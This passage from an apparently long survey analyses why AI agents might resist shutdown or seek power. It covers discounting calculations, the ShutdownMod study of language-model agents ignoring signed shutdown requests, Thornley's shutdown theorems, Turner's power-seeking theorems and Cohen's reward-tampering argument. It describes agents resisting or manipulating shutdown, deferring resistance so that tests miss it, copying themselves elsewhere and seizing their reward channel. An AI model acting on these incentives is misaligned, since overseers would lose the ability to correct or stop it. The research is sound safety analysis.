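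Martin and colleagues prove that these odds can never rise, because the only event that would favour the dangerous environment is the agent's own death, from which it cannot learn. They also prove that in a computable environment, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero along the path it actually follows, even if that path is risky. AIXI still does not conclude that it is immortal. In their example, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its history gives it no reason to think the cliff harmless. Similarly, if AIXI has always kept people from pressing its off switch, its history gives it no reason to think the switch harmless.

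This learning also affects how far ahead the agent looks. A constant perceived risk $L$ works like extra discounting, since a reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k(1-L)^k$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that expects a 5% risk per step has a 1% horizon of 76 steps. Once it no longer expects any risk, its horizon grows to 459 steps. AIXI can therefore become more far-sighted as it survives, even though its discount factor stays the same.

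### How much a shutdown costs the agent

Consider an agent that earns 0.9 per step and learns that its operators will shut it down $D$ steps from now. With geometric discounting, the shutdown costs it

$$0.9\,\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

in present value. It can prevent the shutdown by giving up 1 unit of reward now.

| Discount factor γ | Loss if shutdown is at the next step | In 10 steps | In 50 steps |
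|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0018 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 0.046 |
| 0.99 | 89.1 | 81 | 54 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent resists in all three cases. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it gains by resisting a shutdown at the next step or in 10 steps, but not one in 50. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it never gains by resisting, although it would if resisting reduced its reward by only 0.8 and the shutdown were at the next step. As in the takeover model, the agent has an incentive to resist at any $\gamma$ above 0 when resisting doesn't reduce its reward.

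The table assumes that the agent must act now or not at all. If resisting reduces reward by 1 whenever it happens, the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ does best by waiting until the last step before the shutdown, when the loss it faces is 8.1. It can make this plan 50 steps ahead and work normally until that last step, so a test run 50 steps ahead could fail to detect that the agent will resist. Discounting thus discourages resistance that needs early preparation, such as the agent copying itself to another machine, much more than resistance that works at the last moment.

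Under a hard cut-off, an episodic agent with 30 steps left loses nothing from a shutdown 50 steps away. An agent with a moving window of 30 steps also loses nothing at first, but the shutdown later falls within its window. One step before the shutdown, this agent stands to lose 29 steps of reward, or 26.1 units, more than three times the loss at $\gamma = 0.9$.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, the agent gets −0.1 per step while it runs and 0 after shutdown. A shutdown at the next step becomes a gain of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If bringing about the shutdown incurs a penalty of 1, only the most far-sighted agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$, does so.

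The same trade-off applies to the risks an agent takes with its own survival. A short horizon that makes an agent easier to shut down also makes it less careful to avoid destroying itself by accident. In the perilous environment, suppose that action 2 carries a 10% risk of death instead of 50%, and that the agent discounts geometrically. It takes the risk at every step if $\gamma$ is below 0.89 and never takes it if $\gamma$ is above that.

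### Shutdown near the end of a task

Many tasks give a reward only on completion. If the reward is 1 and finishing takes $n$ more steps, an agent that is shut down now loses a discounted reward of $\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this loss is 0.005 with 50 steps left, 0.35 with 10 and 0.9 with one. A short-sighted agent therefore has the strongest reason to resist shutdown when it has almost finished.

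*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) provides some evidence on this from language-model agents. It tested seven models, 63,000 times in all, by inserting shutdown requests at ten positions in recorded work. The agents could check a request's digital signature to see whether it came from an authorised operator. They failed to comply 0.8% of the time on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers.

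On the software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the earliest part of the work to 1.2% in the latest, though not steadily. Answers that cited nearly finished work also became more common towards the end. This fits the completion-reward model, but more than half of the non-compliant responses on these tasks gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench 2, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of the non-compliance there came from Qwen 3.8 27B, which often described the requests as suspicious, especially early on. Position in the recording doesn't measure how much work remains, and the experiment did not establish that any of these models weighs future rewards as a discounting agent does.

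### Thornley's theorems on patience

The results on AIμ assume an agent that maximizes a numerical reward. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems under weaker assumptions about an agent's preferences. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

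In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. These actions change only the probability of a press at the next step. The table lists the conditions. A *prospect* here is either a definite history or a lottery over several histories.

| Condition | Meaning | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
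| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and uses the prediction to choose now | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Trying to manipulate the button is neither good nor bad in itself | 1 |
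| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A over B | 1 |
| Pareto Indifference | Histories with the same utility at each step and the same shutdown time are equally good | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will give up some utility earlier for enough utility later | 3 |

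Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed reliably tries to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press reliably tries to cause one. The agent loses nothing by manipulating the button in this setting, so the result holds however little it cares about the future, as long as it has a preference.

The Second Theorem shows that an agent will often have such a preference. If it is indifferent between two prospects, then anything better than one of them is also better than the other. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and might live for a short or a long time. In either case, it finds between 0 and 5 facts and prefers finding more. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the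 button.

**The Third Theorem** brings in the cost of manipulation. Write a history as a list of the utilities at each step, with "shutdown" as the last entry if someone presses the button. Patience means that for some utilities $i$ and $j$, some amount $e > 0$ and some factors $k$ and $l$,

$$\langle \mathbf a,\,i-e,\,\mathbf b,\,j+ke,\,\mathbf c\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf a,\,i,\,\mathbf b,\,j,\,\mathbf c\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf a,\,i+e,\,\mathbf b,\,j-le,\,\mathbf c\rangle$$

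The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and the bold letters are sequences of utilities that stay the same. The agent will give up $e$ earlier to gain $ke$ later, and it won't take an extra $e$ earlier if this costs $le$ later. In every such case, at least one of the following is true:

$$\langle \mathbf a,\,i-e,\,\mathbf b,\,j+ke,\,\mathbf c\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf a,\,i,\,\mathbf b,\,\text{shutdown}\rangle$$

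$$\langle \mathbf a,\,i,\,\mathbf b,\,\text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf a,\,i+e,\,\mathbf b,\,j-le,\,\mathbf c\rangle$$

In the first line the agent gives up $e$ to avoid a later shutdown, and in the second it gives up $e$ to cause one. The proof compares the unmodified history $\langle \mathbf a, i, \mathbf b, j, \mathbf c\rangle$ with the one that ends in shutdown. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. If it prefers to continue, Patience implies that some continuation is even better despite the sacrifice of $e$, and the first line follows by Transitivity. If it prefers shutdown, the same reasoning gives the second line. If it is indifferent, both lines hold.

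An agent with geometric discounting will sacrifice reward at one step for a gain $n$ steps later only if the gain is more than $\gamma^{-n}$ times the sacrifice. Over 50 steps, the gain must be more than 194 times the sacrifice at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only about 1.65 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent with a higher $\gamma$ will therefore make a larger sacrifice for the same later gain.

In Thornley's example, the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. It is also indifferent between shutting down at step 2 and continuing for one more step without finding anything. It will therefore give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2 and discover 101 facts instead. A geometric discounter has the required preference whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.495, so an agent doesn't need to be very far-sighted for the theorem to apply. How often an agent will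 meet such an opportunity depends on its abilities and on how well people guard the button.

Thornley considers impatience a promising remedy. Developers could train an agent with a discounted reward, so that it cares less about later steps. But an agent with no patience would be of little use, and a more patient agent will give up more reward to manipulate the button. He therefore asks whether people can always ensure that manipulation would lose the agent more reward than it is willing to give up. In the example with 0.9 reward per step and a shutdown at the next step, that loss would have to exceed 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 89.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

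Developers could also train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts they could be sure the training had worked. An agent might learn to avoid only the particular methods it encountered in training, such as blocking access to the button, and still use misleading arguments or build a decoy. A patient agent would be willing to give up more than an impatient one to find a method that the training had missed.

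### When a shutdown request carries information

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, challenges the use of the First Theorem in arguments about existential catastrophe, but not its proof. In Thornley's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a person may do so. He argues that a request gives the agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that expected to do good by staying on may now prefer to stop. He also argues that an agent that cares about human wishes is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it probably violates one of the theorem's conditions. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

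This is a good objection to applying the theorem to every capable agent, but a weak one to applying it to AIXI. AIXI values only the rewards it expects to receive, so a request to stop gives it a reason to do so only if its world-models predict less reward from continuing. A disaster for people need not reduce the agent's reward. Thorstad's reply to such cases is that anyone who predicts agents indifferent to human wishes must defend that assumption. A standard reward maximizer is indifferent to them by definition, but how closely real systems will resemble one remains in dispute.

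*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a more general argument that agents would resist shutdown, with explicit conditions on what the agent believes about human oversight. If a goal requires the agent to operate until a certain time, an earlier shutdown lowers the expected achievement of the goal "by entailment". Clark uses this point to answer the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argued that an agent with randomly selected desires need not have better than even odds of promoting its own survival. Clark's argument needs no probability distribution over goals, because the loss follows from what the particular goal requires.

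The conclusion is nearly true by definition, as Clark largely accepts, so its conditions matter most. The agent must see no corrective value in human intervention. If it expects overseers to catch its mistakes or teach it about its goal, a shutdown may help. The argument also excludes goals that the agent can delegate or achieve by starting a process that continues without it. Omohundro's chess robot might have such a goal if a copy could play in its place. AIXI does not, because it counts only the rewards it receives itself, not a copy's.

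A reward maximizer's horizon determines how much it loses by being shut down. The loss may be zero for an episodic agent and negligible for one that discounts steeply. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### Agents with no preference about lifespan

Clark's argument assumes complete preferences, as do Thornley's Second and Third Theorems. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers 5 facts to 4 if both histories end at the same step, but has no preference between histories of different lengths. With some further conditions, it treats the probabilities of different lifespans as fixed. Designers make a similar assumption when they interpret $\gamma$ as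 a constant chance of surviving each step. A POST agent can plan far ahead for the case in which it survives, but it will not give up anything to make that case more likely.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which an AI assists a person and can block or cause its own shutdown.

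Thorstad objects that this kind of safety reduces performance too much. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a game lasting two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary reinforcement learner tends to press the button when the longer game offers more coins. An agent trained to be fully neutral is equally likely to choose either length, however many more coins the longer one offers. Thornley's proposal avoids the general loss of foresight that comes with impatience, but the agent also passes up harmless ways to prolong useful work.

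Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple game-playing agents in this way. Thorstad reports that these agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness. But the usefulness score compares an agent only with the best play in a game of the same length, so it does not count the coins an agent loses by choosing the shorter game.

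## Gathering power and resources at different discount rates

The takeover and shutdown calculations assumed a particular opportunity and a particular reward for honest work, so they don't show how often an agent would gain from power across the many rewards it might have. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that agents with a wide range of goals would gain from it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about a version of this claim, using a definition of power that includes the discount factor.

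### Power as average achievable reward

The theorems concern a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an environment with a finite number of states. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can see which state it is in and knows what its actions do. An MDP normally assigns a fixed reward to each state, but Turner and colleagues leave the rewards open and ask which actions would be best under many different assignments.

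They define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from there:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in that state and can't affect its reward. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards at each step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

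In their main example, each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The table compares three states.

| State | POWER | γ near 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end: the agent stays forever | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left: the agent can stay or visit a neighbour, but must then return | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
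| Right: the agent can stay or move to a neighbour and stay there | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent in the dead end gets the same random reward at every step, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand state, it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. In the left-hand state, it can also choose the better of two rewards for the next step, but if the neighbour's reward is larger, the agent can collect it only every other step. This restriction barely affects a short-sighted agent, so the left and right states are almost equally powerful when $\gamma$ is near 0. Their difference grows as $\gamma$ rises.

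POWER always depends on the distribution $\mathcal D$. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has the highest POWER. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves that no measure can avoid this kind of dependence and still rank every pair of situations. It studies agents that maximize the expected utility of a final outcome, when an observer knows almost nothing about their goals. The proof compares two kinds of influence over 10 possible outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the remaining nine at 1/12 each.

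An agent that likes nine outcomes and dislikes one will rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from making one of the good outcomes more likely. An agent that likes only one outcome will make that outcome more likely, which gives it 1/4, compared with 1/9 from ruling out another. So the option a randomly chosen agent is likely to take depends on how many outcomes such agents tend to like. POWER can be used to compare the options only because $\mathcal D$ specifies this.

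### What "most reward functions" means

According to the forum post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an earlier version of the theory assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed across states, and that the agent did not discount the future. Turner and colleagues later replaced the first assumption with a rule that counts the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. In their sense, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the action over the alternative as the reverse.

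*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example with a shutdown state and two rooms. An agent receives a reward of 3 for being shut down, 2 in each of two states in the left room, and 1 in each of two states in the right room, so it chooses shutdown. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the agent prefers the right room. More of the possible arrangements of these rewards favour one of the rooms than favour shutdown.

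Thorstad objects that this count reveals little about any actual agent, because an agent maximizes its own rewards, not a rearrangement of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 couldn't easily have had these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one.

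Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's objection works against reading "most" as a probability. The theorems describe how many reward functions favour an action, and a forecast also needs evidence about which reward functions designers and training are likely to produce. When the reward function is known, one can calculate the agent's best action directly, without counting arrangements.

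### A dead end and a hub

A small example shows how the tendency to keep options open depends on $\gamma$. The agent can enter either a dead end, where it stays forever, or a hub. From the hub, it must move at the next step to one of $n$ states and stay there forever. All rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them before it chooses.

Let $d$ be the reward in the dead end, $h$ the reward in the hub and $m$ the highest reward among the $n$ permanent states. The hub's reward has a share $1-\gamma$ of the total weight and everything after it has a share $\gamma$. The hub is therefore better when

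$$d < (1-\gamma)h+\gamma m$$

For example, if $d=0.7$, $h=0.2$ and $m=0.9$, the agent goes to the hub when $\gamma$ is above 0.714. It accepts a low reward for one step to get a better permanent one.

Because $d$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that the hub is optimal is thus the average of the right-hand side. The average of $h$ is 1/2, and the average of the largest of $n$ uniform draws is $n/(n+1)$, so

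$$P(\text{hub is optimal})=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With $n=3$, this rises from 0.5 at $\gamma=0$ to 0.75 as $\gamma$ nears 1. With $n=1$, it is 0.5 at every $\gamma$ because a hub with one exit offers no later choice. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, gives an example with $n=2$. A player can eat candy forever, or wait a turn and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Waiting is optimal for half of reward functions if the player doesn't care about the future, rising to two-thirds if the future matters a lot.

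Power often takes longer than one step to acquire. Suppose the agent must pass through $k$ states in a row, each with its own random reward and no way back, before it can choose among the permanent options. The probability becomes

$$\frac12+\gamma^k\left(\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac12\right)$$

The table gives the results for three permanent options.

| Discount factor γ | Options after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
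|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.02% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 72.6% |

The factor $\gamma^k$ also determined when a takeover was worthwhile. Adding more options can't fully compensate for a long delay, because the probability of choosing the route to them stays below $(1+\gamma^k)/2$ however large $n$ is. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=10$, this limit is about 67%. With a hard cut-off, the tendency to choose that route disappears if the options come too late to count. An agent that counts 20 steps equally chooses the route to three options 10 steps away with probability 62.5%, while an agent that counts only 10 steps chooses it with probability 50%.

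Half of the agents with $\gamma=0$ still go to the hub because the immediate reward happens to be higher there, so a probability of 50% doesn't mean that the agent avoids power. A short horizon removes the extra incentive to seek power, but an agent may still gain it as a side effect of pursuing something else.

The hub's POWER is $n/(n+1)$ at every discount factor, because the choice is only one step away once the agent is in the hub. With three options, the hub's POWER is 0.75 and the dead end's is 0.5. Going to the hub therefore always counts as seeking power on Turner and colleagues' definition, even for an agent with $\gamma$ near 0 that goes there only half the time. POWER measures how well an agent could do after arriving, while the probability of going there depends on how heavily the agent weights that later reward.

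### Results for every discount factor, and for far-sighted agents

Turner and colleagues prove some results for every $\gamma$, but these require the set of possible paths after one action to contain a copy of the set of paths after the other, with the same timing and only the states relabelled. Their other results compare only where the agent can end up in the long run, and they require an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an infinite future.

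| Result, for most reward functions | Discount factors covered |
|---|---|
| A state has at least as much POWER if its possible paths contain a copy of the other state's | All |
| An action is at least as likely to be optimal if its possible paths contain a copy of the other action's, and the states reached are otherwise out of reach | All |
| A state has at least as much POWER if its long-run outcomes contain a copy of the other state's | γ = 1 |
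| Agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes | Average reward only |
| Agents tend not to end up in any one given permanent state | Average reward only |

The results that hold for all $\gamma$ don't imply a strong tendency. Suppose the agent chooses between a hub that leads to three permanent options and a passage that leads to one, and spends one step in either before reaching an option. The hub's paths contain a copy of the passage's path, so the theorem applies. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that the hub is better approaches 75% as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but is only about 50.25% at $\gamma=0.01$. At $\gamma=0$ the two are equally likely to be optimal.

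The dead end and the hub don't meet this condition. An agent that chooses the dead end enters a permanent state immediately, whereas every path through the hub starts with a temporary state. The tendency to favour the hub can therefore reverse at a moderate discount factor. For example, the rewards 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0 can be distributed among a starting state, a dead end, a hub and the hub's two permanent options in 60 different ways. At $\gamma=0.5$, the dead end is better in 32 of them and the hub in 28. At $\gamma=0.99$, the hub is better in 40 and the dead end in 20. Under the formula for uniform rewards, a hub with at least two options is more likely to be better at any positive $\gamma$, but this need not hold for other reward distributions.

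The results for average reward apply much more widely, because average reward does not depend on what happens before the final outcome. An agent that maximizes average reward will accept any finite delay and any finite loss to reach a slightly better permanent state.

These results have been only partly extended to agents that discount. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at $\gamma=1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. They don't give a general figure for how close $\gamma$ must be, and they leave the corresponding question about which actions are optimal to future work.

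### Shutdown as a permanent state

MDPs often represent shutdown as a permanent state that the agent can't leave. The average-reward theorem then implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown if they can reach other permanent states. In Turner and colleagues' example, a Pac-Man player caught by a ghost remains on a "game over" screen. Staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available, so most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, including most that are unrelated to the game's score. If shutdown is one of 1,001 permanent states with independent uniform rewards, it has only a 0.1% chance of having the highest reward.

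Thorstad doubts that counting states in this way reveals a lasting danger. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it does something harmless like counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents should enter Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to remove. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, we give up the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive.

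Suppose that Dreamland has 100 states and the rest of the environment offers three permanent options. If all 103 rewards are independent, the best one has a 97% chance of being in Dreamland. If all of Dreamland's states have the same reward, the chance falls to 25%. The number of states in a model is partly the modeller's choice, so Thorstad's objection seriously weakens any estimate that depends on that number. The objection doesn't affect the shutdown calculations in the previous section, which compared the reward from staying on with the reward after shutdown.

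Thorstad also presents the preference for the two rooms over shutdown as holding at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues prove their general result about shutdown for average reward. This matters because a short-sighted agent may prefer a good reward in the shutdown state now to a better choice later, as it does in many of the 60 arrangements above.

Even a very far-sighted agent doesn't always choose the state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a state with POWER 3/4, which gives access to three permanent states, and the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3, which gives access to two of the same three. With probability 2/3, the best permanent state is one of those two. In that case, the less powerful route is optimal because passing through the more powerful state would be a detour.

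### Short-term and long-term power

The discount factor can also change which of two states is more powerful. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner imagines two roommates who make a deal. One chooses today's ice cream shop, and the other chooses where they will live next year. The first gains short-term power and the second long-term power.

We can put numbers on this with two starting points. From A, the agent can go directly to any of three permanent states. From B, it must spend one step in a corridor before choosing among nine. With uniform rewards, A has POWER 0.75 at every $\gamma$, and B has

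$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\gamma\,\frac{9}{10}=0.5+0.4\,\gamma$$

B's POWER rises from 0.7 at $\gamma=0.5$, where A is more powerful, to 0.86 at $\gamma=0.9$, where B is more powerful. A and B have equal POWER at $\gamma=0.625$.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that greedier agents might tend to gather short-term power and very patient ones long-term power. He proves that if actions have predictable results and rewards are independent and identically distributed, then at $\gamma=0$ the reachable state with the most POWER, his measure of power, is the one with the most possible next states. At $\gamma=1$, no action can be expected to increase POWER, and staying put, where possible, is among the most power-seeking actions because it keeps every option open.

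Neither fact shows that optimal agents behave this way. An agent with $\gamma=0$ picks the state with the highest immediate reward and ignores how many choices it will have afterwards. An agent that always stayed put to preserve its options would never use them. Turner compares power to money, which consumers earn to spend. An optimal agent may gain power at one step and give it up at the next to reach the state it wants.

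In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith expects myopic agents to be more likely to give up a type of power when they are "done with it", and non-myopic agents to be more likely to want to keep it for a very long time. In the hub example, an agent with a short horizon has no reason to preserve a choice it could use only after its cut-off, but it also has no reason to hand that choice to anyone else unless doing so earns it more reward.

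### From options to resources and control

An agent that keeps its options open is much less alarming than one that takes control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also acknowledge that there is no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

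Thorstad considers this the main gap in the argument. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals could be to benefit humanity, save whales or drink green tea. An argument for catastrophe would also have to show that the agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that removing people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer people to interact with.

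He also distinguishes between a resource being useful for a goal and an agent actually pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This distinction matters for AI systems that may have learned several values. A pure reward maximizer has no such competing values, so it takes a resource whenever it values the later gain more than what it gives up to get it.

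Tarsney finds more support, though still limited, for the claim that agents tend to seek power. He describes a situation by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that an agent can bring about from it. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent chooses the first with probability 1. All-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power might extend the set in this way, although Tarsney notes that this is an idealization.

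He then compares sets that offer different outcomes but have similar shapes. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. If the copy also doesn't touch the larger set's edge, the agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set. These results cover more cases, but many choices still involve giving up one kind of influence for another. For some of those choices, no ranking by power predicts what a random agent will do.

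Tarsney's agents have no discount factor. They care about the final outcome, so a delay matters to them only if it changes that outcome. Part of his first result also applies to agents that discount. If an agent can get extra options without losing any existing ones, it never does worse by taking them, whatever its $\gamma$. But $\gamma$ limits how much reward it will give up for options that it can use only later.

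The problem of ranking different kinds of power largely disappears when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for any expected-utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be easier to predict in an AI system that could realistically gain such control than in one surrounded by rivals of similar strength. Even with that chance, the agent might not seek power if its alternatives were already very good or the attempt required large sacrifices. A short-sighted agent might also not try because the gain would come too late, as in the takeover model.

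Gaining power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer to one another, because one person can then be sure of getting their way only if the others can't stop them.

### What changes for AIXI

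The theorems cover optimal agents that know a finite, fully observable environment. AIμ fits this description if its environment is a finite MDP. AIXI doesn't, because it has to learn what its actions do, and some important facts may stay hidden from it.

Turner and colleagues use an example to show how ignorance changes how much power an agent really has. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one permanent state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. There are so many actions that an agent choosing at random would almost certainly never find the two that lead to the third and fourth states.

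An agent that knows everything has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three permanent states. An agent that hasn't discovered the special actions has only one usable option there, but two on the left. With uniform rewards, an agent at the start averages 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the five states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. AIXI's search for power would likewise depend on which options its world-models predicted, so it could overlook a powerful option or pursue one that didn't exist.

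Counting states is also difficult for AIXI because it conditions on its entire history, which never repeats. Suppose we treated each history as a separate state with its own independent random reward. As long as the agent stayed alive and the environment allowed the same range of actions and percepts, every history would lead to an equally large tree of later histories. A locked room would then offer as many options as control of a factory, since even useless actions would produce different histories. The theorems distinguish the two only if the model groups histories by shared features, such as the agent's location or the resources it controls.

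The calculation for a particular opportunity still works if we replace the true probabilities with AIXI's own predictions. Let $\bar d$, $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ be the rewards per step that AIXI expects in the dead end, in the hub and after its choice there. AIXI goes to the hub when $(1-\gamma)\bar h+\gamma\bar m>\bar d$. The term $\bar m$ can include the value of what AIXI expects to learn before it makes that choice. The claim that most reward functions would lead the agent to the hub doesn't carry over to AIXI without further assumptions.

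In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", although he still considered its narrow technical claims correct. He dismissed it because it gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. In his view, trained agents don't optimize for reward. This is an important objection to using the theorems to predict how trained systems will behave, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximizes expected reward by definition.

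## Why a far-sighted agent would take control of its reward

The theorems about power assume that the agent knows its reward function. An agent in the real world receives its reward through a physical device, such as a keyboard or a sensor, and has to learn from experience what the reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this gives a sufficiently advanced agent a reason to take control of the device. Cohen explains the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument rests on six assumptions, several of which are plausible only if the agent looks far enough ahead.

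### The magic box

Cohen imagines a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always accurate, so a badly chosen measure can't be the cause of a bad outcome. The designers want an AI that takes actions to raise the number.

The designers point a camera at the screen, and software reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. They use this setup because nobody has found a convincing way to turn the instruction "make the world better" into a program that selects actions as they intend.

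The agent has to work out where its rewards come from. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. "Proximal" means closer to the agent's own computation, and there are other proximal hypotheses, such as that the reward equals the signal in a certain wire. The distal and proximal hypotheses fit all past rewards equally well as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box.

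An agent sure of the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world. Cohen notes that it might still seek power to make sure things went well, but by assumption the result would be good. An agent sure of the proximal hypothesis would instead try to control what the camera sees.

To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent could write a 1 on paper and hold it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It would receive a reward of 1, which would refute the distal hypothesis. The test can't come out the other way, because the box affects the agent's reward only through the camera. More generally, Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". People send a reward to show that something in the world has pleased them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

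Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem, because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would solve it. He also expects a version of the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers a goal from recorded human behaviour. Such an agent could conclude that the purpose of the behaviour was to get human-like actions entered into its machine, although Cohen thinks it might find this hypothesis less plausible from the start.

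### The six assumptions

| Assumption | How the horizon matters |
|---|---|
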